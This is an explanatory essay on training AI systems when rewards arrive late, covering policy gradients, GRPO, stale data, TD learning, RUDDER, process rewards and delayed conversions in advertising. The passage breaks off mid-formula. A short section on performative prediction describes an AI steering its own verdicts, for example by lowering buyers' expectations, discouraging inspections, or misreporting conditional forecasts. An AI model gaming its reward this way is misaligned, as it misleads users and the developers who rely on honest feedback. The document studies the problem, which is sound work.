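# Training AI on verdicts that arrive late: delayed verification and credit assignment

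## What it means for a reward to arrive late

Developers train many AI systems with rewards. The system produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well when scoring takes seconds, as with arithmetic or code that a test can run. It is harder when verification is delayed, meaning that nobody can score an answer accurately until weeks, months or years after the system gave it. A forecast can't be scored until the event happens, advice until its consequences are known, or a research idea until someone runs the experiment. Delayed verification brings with it the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which answers, or which steps within an answer, caused a result.

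Suppose someone asks a chatbot in March which of two used cars to buy, an eight-year-old hatchback or a cheaper saloon with more miles on it. The chatbot recommends the hatchback in an answer that takes twenty seconds to write and runs to about 500 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The buyer clicks thumbs-up, and at this point the developer has only that click as evidence that the answer read well. The buyer pays for the car in April, it passes an inspection in June, and in October the gearbox needs a repair that costs a third of the purchase price. By the following March, the buyer has a year of bills to add up and could tell the developer whether the advice was any good. Even then, they couldn't compare those bills with the saloon's, because someone else owns it.

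The year of bills is a slow verdict, which evaluates an answer accurately but arrives late or is expensive to obtain. The click is a fast signal. It is available immediately but only approximates the slow verdict. A developer who trains the chatbot on clicks is using the fast signal as a proxy reward.

### Training by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. When researchers treat the model in training as this set of probabilities, they call it the policy. The policy samples an answer to the car question rather than looking up its best one, so it may answer "hatchback" today and "saloon" tomorrow.

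The answer then receives a reward, which is a single number. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the two usual sources of that number. For mathematics and code, a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on it. For open-ended requests such as meal plans, a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, predicts how well people would like the answer. In both cases, training aims to maximize the average reward. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that models trained with a checker on mathematics did worse than ordinary chat models on everyday requests. Training only on tasks with instant verdicts therefore may not produce good everyday advice.

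What remains is a rule for turning rewards into changes in the model. Most current methods use some form of policy gradient, and the simplest is

change to the model = step size × (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here π(answer | question) is the probability that the policy gives this answer. The last factor, its gradient, is the direction to nudge the model's internal numbers to make the answer more likely. The update moves the model in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

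The baseline reduces noise. Suppose a satisfied buyer counts as 1 and a disappointed one as 0, and seven in ten buyers are satisfied whatever the chatbot tells them. Without a baseline, seven in ten answers get the same upward push, whether the advice was good or bad. With a baseline of 0.7, a good result counts for +0.3 and a bad one for −0.7, so the pushes on an answer that does no better than usual cancel out on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. It changes only the scatter around that average, which is worst when rewards are plain zeros and ones.

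Older methods train a separate model to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same question many times (64 in that paper) and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The good answer gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's number. If all four answers earn the same reward, they all get zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

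GRPO is poorly suited to the car example because it compares the scores of several answers to the same question. A checker can mark 64 solutions to one equation, but the buyer buys only one car, so the other 63 answers never get a slow verdict. A whole group of answers can get real verdicts only when a single event determines all their scores, as an election result does for every forecast of that election.

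### Many steps or many months

People use "delayed reward" for two situations that have little in common. In one, the model takes many steps before receiving a single reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives typical lengths: about 500 tokens for a school arithmetic problem, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for an agent, a model that works through a task over tens of turns with tools. In one software-repair set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives each of those tokens the same credit, so when a task fails, one wrong tool call on turn 3 and the dozens of sensible calls after it are penalized equally. Several methods divide the reward more finely. The delay here is in steps and need not involve any calendar time. Once the tests return a verdict, a developer who doubts it can restore the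 task at turn 3 and run it again.

In the other situation, the answer may be a single paragraph, but the verdict takes months to arrive. More computing power does not make the gearbox fail sooner, and nobody can repeat April to find out how the saloon would have done. The textbook uses the term "bandit framing" for training that treats the whole answer as one action with one reward. The car advice is a bandit problem in which the reward comes a year after the action.

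The policy-gradient formula has no term for the time that passes before a reward arrives. Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with a discount factor, which shrinks rewards according to how many steps away they are, but training on human feedback almost always sets it to 1, so it has no effect. The formula gives the same update for a good answer about cars whether the reward arrives in a second or in a year. Delay does change the conditions in which the formula is applied: which model is there to update, how many verdicts there are, and what else happened in the meantime.

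*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for forecasting that is a nearly pure case of calendar delay. The delay is one day, which is about as short as this kind gets. At eight each evening, the model searches the web and gives probabilities for events due the next day. The system stores the whole record, looks up the outcomes the following evening, fills in the rewards and only then updates the model.

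Business decisions often involve many steps spread over many months. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated produce wholesaler whose buyer is a language model. The model works through 90 mornings with up to 60 tool calls each, and a restaurant that gets a short delivery orders less some weeks later. The simulator can run through those 90 days as fast as the computer allows, but at a real wholesaler they would take 90 days.

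### What goes wrong while the verdict is out

Waiting causes a direct loss, because the chatbot keeps giving March's advice until it gets feedback. Mathematicians have measured this loss in a simple setting, the bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the regret when the payoffs follow fixed odds but multiplies it when an adversary can set them. Later bounds are lower. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the extra regret under fixed odds depends on how many observations are missing, not on how long the learner plays. Against an adversary, the best bounds are now additive too, though the added term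 grows with the length of play.

These results are too reassuring for language models. The bandit's options stay the same while it waits, but a developer keeps training a language model on other things. By the time the bills are in, the model that recommended the hatchback is no longer quite the same. Its old answer is now stale data, meaning that an earlier version of the model produced it, and the policy gradient is exact only for answers sampled from the current version.

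One correction is to multiply each old answer's update by a ratio, the probability that the present model would give that answer divided by the probability that the old model gave it. An answer then counts for more if it has become more likely and for less if it has become less likely. The correction is right on average, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes per token compound. If each of the 500 tokens in the car advice has become just 1% more likely since March, the ratio is 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145. If each has become 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.007, and the verdict has almost no effect on the model.

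If one answer in a batch of 64 has a ratio of 145 and all the others have a ratio of 1, that answer carries 70% of the total weight. Statisticians measure this concentration with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 2, so the developer learns roughly as much from the 64 verdicts as from two equally weighted ones.

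Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stable Asynchrony*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using answers up to ten updates old, and capped the ratio at 8, which had delayed trouble longest among the capping and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size still collapsed, the model then diverged sharply from the versions that had written the answers, and both its reward and its accuracy on fresh problems dropped abruptly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists other remedies in current use. Some clip the ratio token by token, some mask the outlying tokens, and one clips an average ratio per token, which turns the 145 back into 1.01. All of them gain stability by departing from the exact correction. Huang and colleagues instead shrank each update as the effective sample size fell and chose a baseline suited to stale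 data, which kept training stable at a lag of 128 updates.

That is impressive, but still far from a year. A developer who updated a chatbot once an hour would make about 8,800 updates in a year. Engineers designed these corrections for systems in which answers wait in a queue while training continues, and according to the textbook, such systems are built on the assumption that data is nearly fresh. Results from that setting give little reason to expect the ratio to make a months-old verdict usable.

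Once a late verdict arrives, somebody has to match it to its cause. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience, and notes that most real feedback carries little or no information about causes.

Part of the problem is matching late rewards to the decisions that earned them. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) deals with orders that customers may change or cancel up to 14 days later. Tuesday's cash mixes Tuesday's sales with cancellations of last week's. The reward for Tuesday's decision is Tuesday's immediate revenue, adjusted for later changes to Tuesday's orders and cancellations of them. A seller who keeps order numbers can match each adjustment to the original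 order. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that can't do this because it sees only the total reward that arrives in each round. The loss is surprisingly small. If the learner knows the expected delay, the extra regret is still roughly an additive term, as it is when each reward is labelled with the decision that earned it.

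Better records may not settle causation, however. In an example adapted from Zhang to car recommendations, half of all buyers drive long distances, but the chat logs do not show which half. By luck, every long-distance driver gets the hatchback and everyone else gets the saloon, and all of them are content. Hatchbacks might have pleased everybody and saloons only the short-distance drivers, or saloons might have pleased everybody and hatchbacks only the long-distance drivers. The logs fit both possibilities equally well, so the developer cannot learn which car is the better recommendation on average, however many such logs it collects.

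Language models do poorly at this kind of inference about their own conduct. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which nine leading models did the buying and customers cut their orders after short deliveries. The model connected the falling orders in writing with its own earlier shortfalls in only 21.4% of those quarters. On day 33, one run of Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the decline to outside demand, and it began to protect its customers on day 71. A run of Gemini 4 Argon identified the cause through what amounted to an experiment. It had guaranteed full deliveries to two of its six customers, and by day 10 only the other four had halved their orders. This comparison requires more than one case, so the owner of a single hatchback can't make it.

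Later events add noise even when the causal story is clear. Another driver hits the car, or fuel prices double, or the gearbox happens to be one of the bad ones. Sound advice then gets a poor verdict and careless advice a good one, and the only cure is numbers. Suppose a new version of the chatbot really is better and raises the share of contented buyers from 50% to 55%. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting that, at the usual 5% significance level, needs

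(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

verdicts on each version, or some 3,100 buyers whom the developer has to follow for a year. Halving the improvement to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 6,300 per version. Training does not stop to run significance tests, but the same noise goes into its updates. A mathematics checker could supply 3,100 verdicts in an afternoon. For cars the result would come in more than a year after the first question, when the developer has very likely retired both versions.

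If a developer looks at the data early, some outcomes will be censored, meaning that they haven't been observed yet. In June the hatchback has needed no repair, and the database shows "no fault" both for a car that will never break down and for one whose gearbox will fail in four months. Counting every car without a recorded fault as a success makes recent advice look better than it is, because recently bought cars have had less time to fail. In advertising, looking early makes recent advertisements seem less effective than they are, because a customer who buys three weeks after seeing one is recorded until then as someone who did not buy. *DMRL* (2026) mentions such false-negative labels, and advertisers have statistical models for handling them.

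Leaving out unresolved cases is simpler but loses data. Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of their questions because no outcome could be retrieved at the scheduled time, a day after the forecast. They acknowledge the waste and leave longer delays to future work. The discarded questions may also differ in kind from the rest, since postponed events and slow official statistics would be over-represented among them. The model would then learn mostly from questions that resolve promptly. Some results are never recorded at all. In the simulated wholesaler, shoppers who find an empty shelf leave, and no sales log shows what they would have bought, so the worse the buyer's stocking decisions are, the more of their cost goes unrecorded.

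The last difficulty is that an answer can change the outcome by which people later judge it. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that announces the fastest route, which then jams because so many drivers take it. Similarly, a popular chatbot that recommends one model of hatchback to thousands of people will push up that car's price. The chatbot could also affect the verdict more directly. If the verdict is the buyer's reported satisfaction, a warning that all old cars need expensive repairs will make the buyer more forgiving in October without making the car any better. If the verdict is the number of faults on record, advice to skip the June inspection will improve it because fewer faults will be recorded.

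This can happen without any developer intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways it could happen. A model might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn only from historical cases, where influence is impossible, and then be used in a setting with information showing that its predictions can influence outcomes. Asking for predictions conditional on each action people might take in response does not fully solve the problem. This is meant to cut the path from prediction to outcome, but a predictor can misreport some of the conditional predictions to steer which action people take. Advice is more exposed to this problem than prediction, because its purpose is to change what people do.

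### The basic choice

The developer of the car chatbot has four options. The first is to wait for the year of bills and train on them, which means working with few verdicts, old answers and noisy results. The second is to predict the final bill from early evidence, such as the June inspection or the first three months of costs. This works as long as that evidence still predicts the bill once the model is being trained against it. The third is to simulate the year, either in software or by having a model write out what would probably happen. The verdict then arrives in minutes, but it is only as good as the simulation. The fourth is to ignore the outcome and reward the chatbot in March based on a competent mechanic's opinion of its advice.

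## How one final reward is divided among many steps in games and long reasoning

Researchers developed most methods for late rewards on games, where the delay is in steps. An agent may make hundreds of moves before the game shows a score. The classic method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988. As *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains, the learner uses a prediction in place of the missing reward. It estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from that position to the end. After each move it corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

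v(s) ← v(s) + α × [r + γ v(s′) − v(s)]

In this formula, s is the old state, s′ the new one, r any reward received on the move, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The bracket is the TD error, the gap between the learner's current estimate and its estimate one move earlier. If a chess position valued at 0.5 leads to one valued at 0.7, with no reward on the way and no discounting, the error is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.1 then raises the first value to 0.52 before the game is over.

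The weakness is that the final reward is slow to affect the values of early states. For example, a chain of ten states might have a reward of 1 at the end, a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting and all values starting at zero. In the first episode, or complete run through the chain, only the tenth state's value changes, from 0 to 0.1. In the second, the ninth state's value rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each further episode affects one more state, and that state's first increase is a tenth of the previous state's, so the first state's value doesn't change until the tenth episode, and then by only 10⁻¹⁰. After 100 episodes it is about 0.55, though the correct value is 1.

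*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger claim that the number of updates TD needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the delay. In this simple chain, only the size of the first correction changes exponentially with the delay. The number of episodes needed to get halfway to the correct value grows roughly in proportion to the chain's length, which is still slow in a game with thousands of moves.

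The alternative is to wait for the full return, which is the total reward of the episode, and move the value of every visited state towards it. The first state in the chain then rises to 0.1 in the first episode. The estimates from this Monte Carlo method are unbiased, meaning right on average, but noisy, because the return also depends on everything else that happened in the episode.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built a task that shows how noisy total scores can be. An agent explores a maze where it may find a painted square, spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and then must pick the matching square from a line-up. In the main version, each apple is worth five points, and the points from apples have a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. In a simpler version, picking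 the right square earned 10 points. Suppose one way of exploring always earned those 10 points and another never did. A learner that compared total scores would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 630 / 10² ≈ 99 episodes of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Discounting reduces this noise, but it also shrinks the reward that matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

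### Turning predictions into rewards

RUDDER turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. The agent first plays complete episodes and stores them with their final scores. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, then learns to predict the final return after every step. The change in that prediction becomes the reward for the step:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

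An ordinary policy-gradient method then trains the agent on these new rewards. Suppose an adventure game gives a reward of 1 for opening the last door and 0 otherwise, and the network predicts 0.30 before the first move.

| Step | What the agent does | Predicted final reward | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks down a corridor | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up a key | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 3 | Walks back | 0.80 | 0 |
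| 4 | Loses health to a guard | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 5 | Opens the door | 0.95 | +0.35 |

The game's final reward is 1 and the last prediction was 0.95, so RUDDER adds the missing 0.05 as a correction at the end. The step rewards, the correction and the initial 0.30 add up to 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward without changing its total leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only slow learning. With perfect predictions, no future reward is left to estimate, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards for each action.

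The benefit is clearest in a lost game. If the guard had killed the agent at step 4, that step would have earned −0.80, but picking up the key would still have earned +0.50. An equal split of the final result would have given both steps the same credit.

If the screen shows the key in the agent's inventory, the network can leave its prediction unchanged when the agent picks up the key and raise it only at a later frame where the key is still visible. That later frame then gets the credit instead of the pickup. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive frames and trains it to predict the final score at every step, which favours recognising important events early.

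One test was a grid game of 20 moves in which only the first two matter, and the right opening loses 50 points before it earns 150 at the end. RUDDER solved it in about 1,050 episodes on average, while Q(λ), a TD method that passes each error back over several steps at once, needed about 187,000. The gains were much less uniform on Atari games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained agents on 52 of them using a standard policy-gradient method, with and without RUDDER. The agents with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29, and the standard method did better on the rest. In Asterix, RUDDER raised the final score from 29,513 to 102,930, but in Asteroids the average score during training was 4,905 with RUDDER and 22,065 without it. The improvement was most consistent on four games chosen for their late rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest.

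These results are out of date, since *Agent57* (2020) reports scores above the human average on all four games, including 251 against a human average of 161 in Bowling and 2,624 against 1,188 in Venture. RUDDER's lasting contribution is the idea of rewarding changes in a prediction, which reappears in later work on language models.

Other researchers tried simpler divisions. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the return evenly over all steps and others that fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that a late evaluation need not be a sum, since a person who judges a long performance gives extra weight to its most striking moments. They trained a model that learns both a reward and a weight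 for each step, and tested it on simulated robots with rewards that arrived after 5 to 500 steps. It outperformed methods that assume a plain sum. This matters for slow everyday verdicts because a single event, such as a gearbox failure, can outweigh eleven months of low running costs.

### Working backwards from the result

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticized temporal-difference methods for using time as a stand-in for relevance. The common variants give more credit to recent actions, whether or not those actions affected the reward. The paper's alternative estimates how likely it is, given the result, that the agent took a particular action earlier.

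Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state x, and let h(a | x, X) be the probability that it took a, given that it later reached state X. The advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour, is then

A(x, a) = r(x, a) − r̄(x) + average of Σ γᵏ × [h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x) − 1] × Rₖ

The first two terms compare the action's immediate reward with the usual one. The sum runs over later steps k, where the agent reaches state Xₖ and receives reward Rₖ.

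Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, and 80% of the episodes that reach the treasure began with a left turn. The ratio for left is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so a treasure worth 1 adds 0.6 to left's advantage. The ratio for right is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the treasure subtracts 0.6 from right's advantage. If the first turn made no difference, both ratios would be 1 and the treasure would not change either advantage. A single episode also updates both actions, including the one the agent did not take.

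The hard part is learning h. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of the result after action a divided by its probability under the policy as a whole. Learning h accurately therefore means learning how the action changes the probability of the result, and this has to be learned from completed episodes.

In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version on a problem structured like taking an umbrella in the morning to stay dry in the afternoon. Only the first of 50 actions matters, and it changes the last reward from −0.02 to +0.02. Every earlier step gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random, so the noise over the whole episode has a standard deviation of about 0.7, 35 times the size of the final reward. Given a perfect model of h, their method learned the right first action much faster than an earlier hindsight method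 that left immediate rewards unweighted. It also did better in long-delay tests where it had to learn h. Ordinary methods with a learned value function were still better when useful feedback came soon after the action.

Hung and colleagues instead use the agent's memory in a method called Temporal Value Transport. When the agent in the maze task reaches the line-up, it retrieves its memory of the painted square to predict how well it will do. The algorithm uses this recall as evidence that the earlier moment mattered, and adds the predicted value to the reward for that moment. The 30 seconds of apple collecting in between receives none of this extra reward. They acknowledge that the method is partly heuristic, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that, unlike RUDDER, it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

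### Rewards for the steps of a solution

Language model training usually divides the reward much more crudely, since methods such as GRPO give every token the credit for the whole answer. Zhang found 56 finer methods in papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 21 were for reasoning, 31 were for agents or for both reasoning and agents, and 4 were for several agents working together.

Many methods use process rewards, which score intermediate steps, while outcome rewards score only the final result. In an influential 2023 study, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a model's mathematical solutions and trained a verifier on their labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this improved performance by about 8% compared with training the verifier on final answers alone.

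Human marking is expensive, so later methods derive step scores from outcomes. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses an idea much like RUDDER's. It trains a verifier on final answers to estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. If this estimate drops sharply after a step, AutoPSV labels that step as the first error. Another approach has the model finish the solution many times from each intermediate point and counts how often it succeeds. This needs no trained verifier, but it takes a lot of computation and the counts are noisy.

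When a program can check each step, there is no need to estimate that step's share of the final reward. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three such games. For Sudoku, with 40 blank cells, the checker had the solved grid and gave a reward of 1 for each correct digit. For Minesweeper, it calculated the chance of a mine under each cell and rewarded the safest move. For tic-tac-toe, it searched ahead with 10,000 simulations per move and rewarded the best move. Training then compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts, so a good third move could earn credit even in a game the model later lost.

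The untrained model solved 3.9% of the Sudokus. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 48.4%, and training with the step checker raised it to 56.3%. Training with step scores estimated from 100 trial completions reached only 34.7%, which is worse than using no step scores. In Minesweeper, training with the checker raised success to 10.4%, compared with 3.9% for outcome rewards. The skills also transferred slightly to seven general reasoning benchmarks, where the models trained with step checkers gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points on average and those trained on outcomes gained about half a point or less.

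A solved Sudoku grid gives the checker far more information than a single pass or fail, so part of the gain in these comparisons comes from better evidence and only part from dividing credit well. The quality of that evidence also matters a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues cut the tic-tac-toe search to 100 simulations per move, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Its average result when moving first fell from −0.31 to −0.48, where 0 is perfect play, and its scores fell on all seven general benchmarks.

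They also give a mathematical reason why outcome rewards struggle on long tasks. Suppose a task succeeds only if all T steps are right, and each step is right independently with probability p. The learning signal from step rewards is proportional to T, while the signal from an outcome reward is proportional to T × pᵀ. With 40 steps and a 90% chance of getting each one right, pᵀ is about 0.015, so the outcome signal is about 68 times weaker. This is because only about one attempt in 68 succeeds, and a failed attempt gives little information about which step went wrong.

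### Going back to try again

A more direct way to test whether a step mattered is to return to it and try something else. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. The model writes solutions to a problem until one fails. It then rereads that solution, names the first wrong step and goes back to just before it. From there it writes four new continuations, and a checker marks their final answers.

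The four continuations share the same opening, so any difference in their results must come from what follows. Training compares them with one another, as GRPO does, but changes only the probabilities of the new text. The rest of each training batch consists of four solutions written from the beginning.

Samanta and colleagues also explain theoretically why the choice of restart point matters. If only a fraction p of the points in a solution leave real room for improvement, perfectly identifying those points cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and increases the progress per update by a factor of 1/p. If one point in ten is worth revisiting, an update needs one hundredth as many samples and makes ten times as much progress. The analysis covers a single update, not a whole training run.

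In practice the gains were smaller. The researchers trained two open models, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. Resetting to a step the model chose itself gave the best result on seven sets for the larger model and six for the smaller. Resetting to a random step did about as well as plain GRPO, so the benefit came from choosing the step. On a set of 383 coding problems, the method reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO.

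The benchmark results are uneven, though. On the olympiad problems themselves, the larger model scored 26.0% before any training and 25.5% after this training. Its largest gain was in physics, where it scored 45.5% against 26.9% for GRPO, but its score had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across three training runs.

The model was also only moderately good at finding its own mistakes. On the coding problems, about half of its restart points came before the first error, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. The rest came after it, which left the error in the opening shared by all four continuations. At least one continuation succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the opening was free of errors and in 16.3% when it was not, so the model sometimes recovers from a mistake it has already made.

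Resets work well for mathematics because the text so far is nearly all that needs restoring. Zhang points out that if an agent has sent emails or changed files, feeding the old text back into the model does not restore the outside world. Comparing two actions gives an unbiased measure of their effect only if both start from the same restored state and the same rules govern what follows. Even with pure text, Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance.

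### Whether a final reward is enough

Given all this effort to score individual steps, it is surprising that theory does not show them to be necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a learner that has a fixed set of recorded episodes and knows only the total reward of each. The learner searches for a rule that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the rule whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It can then use any method designed for step rewards. They proved that, with high probability, the error in judging a new policy this way is at most a constant times

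H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes, |R| is the number of candidate rules, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in any particular state than the policy that produced the records did.

C is based on ratios for single steps, while earlier analyses used ratios for whole episodes, which could be enormous. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to make each of 100 choices, and the choices don't affect which states come up later, the ratio is 1.1 for a single step but 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, for the whole episode. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps.

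The error still grows with H^(3/2) and falls with the square root of n, so going from 10 steps to 100 takes 1,000 times as many episodes to keep the same guarantee, assuming coverage doesn't change. For language models, coverage is the harder condition to meet. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so the last state and the last token together determine the whole answer. The ratio for that step is then the ratio for the whole answer, and the large saving disappears. Learning from step rewards faces the same difficulty, so its comparison with learning from a final reward still holds.

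This also explains how the theorem can be consistent with the vanishing signal that Yuan and colleagues describe. The theorem assumes records that already contain enough good actions. A model that solves one problem in 68 produces few such records, and one that never succeeds produces none. Process rewards help such models collect better data.

Jia and colleagues also show that when a checker or repeated completions are available, a step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected result, can serve as an optimal process reward. The expected result itself may not be optimal. A model given a reward of 0.9 for every step taken from a promising position could collect more reward by adding idle steps than by finishing, whereas an idle step has an advantage of zero. RUDDER follows the same principle because it rewards changes in its prediction.

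### When the delay is calendar time

The car chatbot gives a single short answer, so dividing its reward more finely among the tokens would help little. None of the methods above makes the slow verdict arrive sooner, but some can make better use of what the developer learns in the meantime.

The simplest approach is to store each answer until its reward arrives, as the forecasting loop in *FutureWorld* does. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a study of several agents learning together under delays, uses a buffer to match late rewards to their actions, and notes that uncorrected stale data introduces a bias that grows with the delay. Without this matching, value estimates can even diverge. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states and no rewards, so the correct values are zero. Crediting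 each state with the TD error from one step later makes almost any initial estimates grow without limit.

TD learning and RUDDER can help if informative events occur during the wait. Suppose records from earlier buyers show that 70% have a good year, and that this rises to 80% among those whose car passes its June inspection. The developer can then give the March answer a provisional reward in June, nine months before the final bills. This works only after a first group of buyers has completed the year. The benefit comes from the prediction. Dividing the reward among steps doesn't help here, because RUDDER would credit the rise from 70% to 80% to the inspection, and the chatbot did nothing in June.

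Ramesh and colleagues proved that Hindsight Credit Assignment can reduce noise even when there is only a single step. In a test with two possible actions and a perfect hindsight model, the variance of the updates fell from 5.99 to 0.11. The method might suit a choice between a hatchback and a saloon, but a free-form answer has far too many alternatives. It also works poorly when verdicts take a long time to arrive. The probabilities in h depend on the policy that acted, so researchers usually train the hindsight model only on the latest data, but with a one-year delay even the latest verdicts are about last year's policy. Temporal Value Transport offers even less, because the developer's log already records which answer each buyer received.

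A step checker can score part of the answer on the day it is given. A program could confirm the hatchback's mileage, price and insurance cost, and the developer could penalize any errors. But an answer can get every figure right and still recommend the wrong car. To score the recommendation itself in March, the developer would need someone to judge how it is likely to turn out, which amounts to training on approval.

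Resets help least with the car advice. The developer can return to the middle of the answer and generate four other endings in seconds, but only a simulation could show how those endings would turn out. Zhang closely examined 42 of the methods for language models and found that 19 were meant to address limited replay and 32 the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps. Both problems are extreme in the car advice.

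When an answer counts as a single step, H is 1, so the length penalty disappears from the bound by Jia and colleagues and the main term is √(C / n). Here n is the number of verdicts, and C is the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. Waiting for verdicts keeps n small and makes C large. In the earlier example of the car advice, C reached 145, so the guarantee would require 145 times as many verdicts as it would for an unchanged model.

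Dividing the reward becomes worthwhile again when a job involves many decisions over months, as at the simulated produce wholesaler. A RUDDER-style predictor trained on completed quarters could penalize a short delivery on the morning it happens, weeks before the customer orders less.

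## How advertising and recommendation systems learn before results are in

Online advertisers were dealing with late results long before anyone trained a chatbot. Someone may click on an ad for running shoes on Monday and buy the shoes the following week, or never. Advertisers call such a purchase a conversion. An advertising company such as Criteo needs to know the chance of a conversion because a click is worth that chance multiplied by the value of the sale.

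The delay between click and conversion can last from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a set of Criteo records from 2020, 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest came fairly evenly over a long period. A developer can wait 30 days for correct labels, but the model will then be a month out of date. Training on yesterday's clicks keeps the model current but mislabels as failures many clicks that will still lead to a purchase. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe this dilemma for systems that retrain continually to keep up with what customers want.

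### Clicks that have not yet led to a purchase

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed training on recent clicks while allowing for purchases that haven't happened yet. His method fits two models jointly. One predicts p, the chance that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other predicts how long the purchase will take if there is one, and assumes that the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ days. So if a purchase is still to come, its chance of arriving in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the advertiser has already waited.

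Recent clicks are censored, so the chance of seeing no purchase after t days is the sum of two terms. As *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, one is for customers who will never buy and the other for those who haven't bought yet:

P(no purchase after t days) = (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

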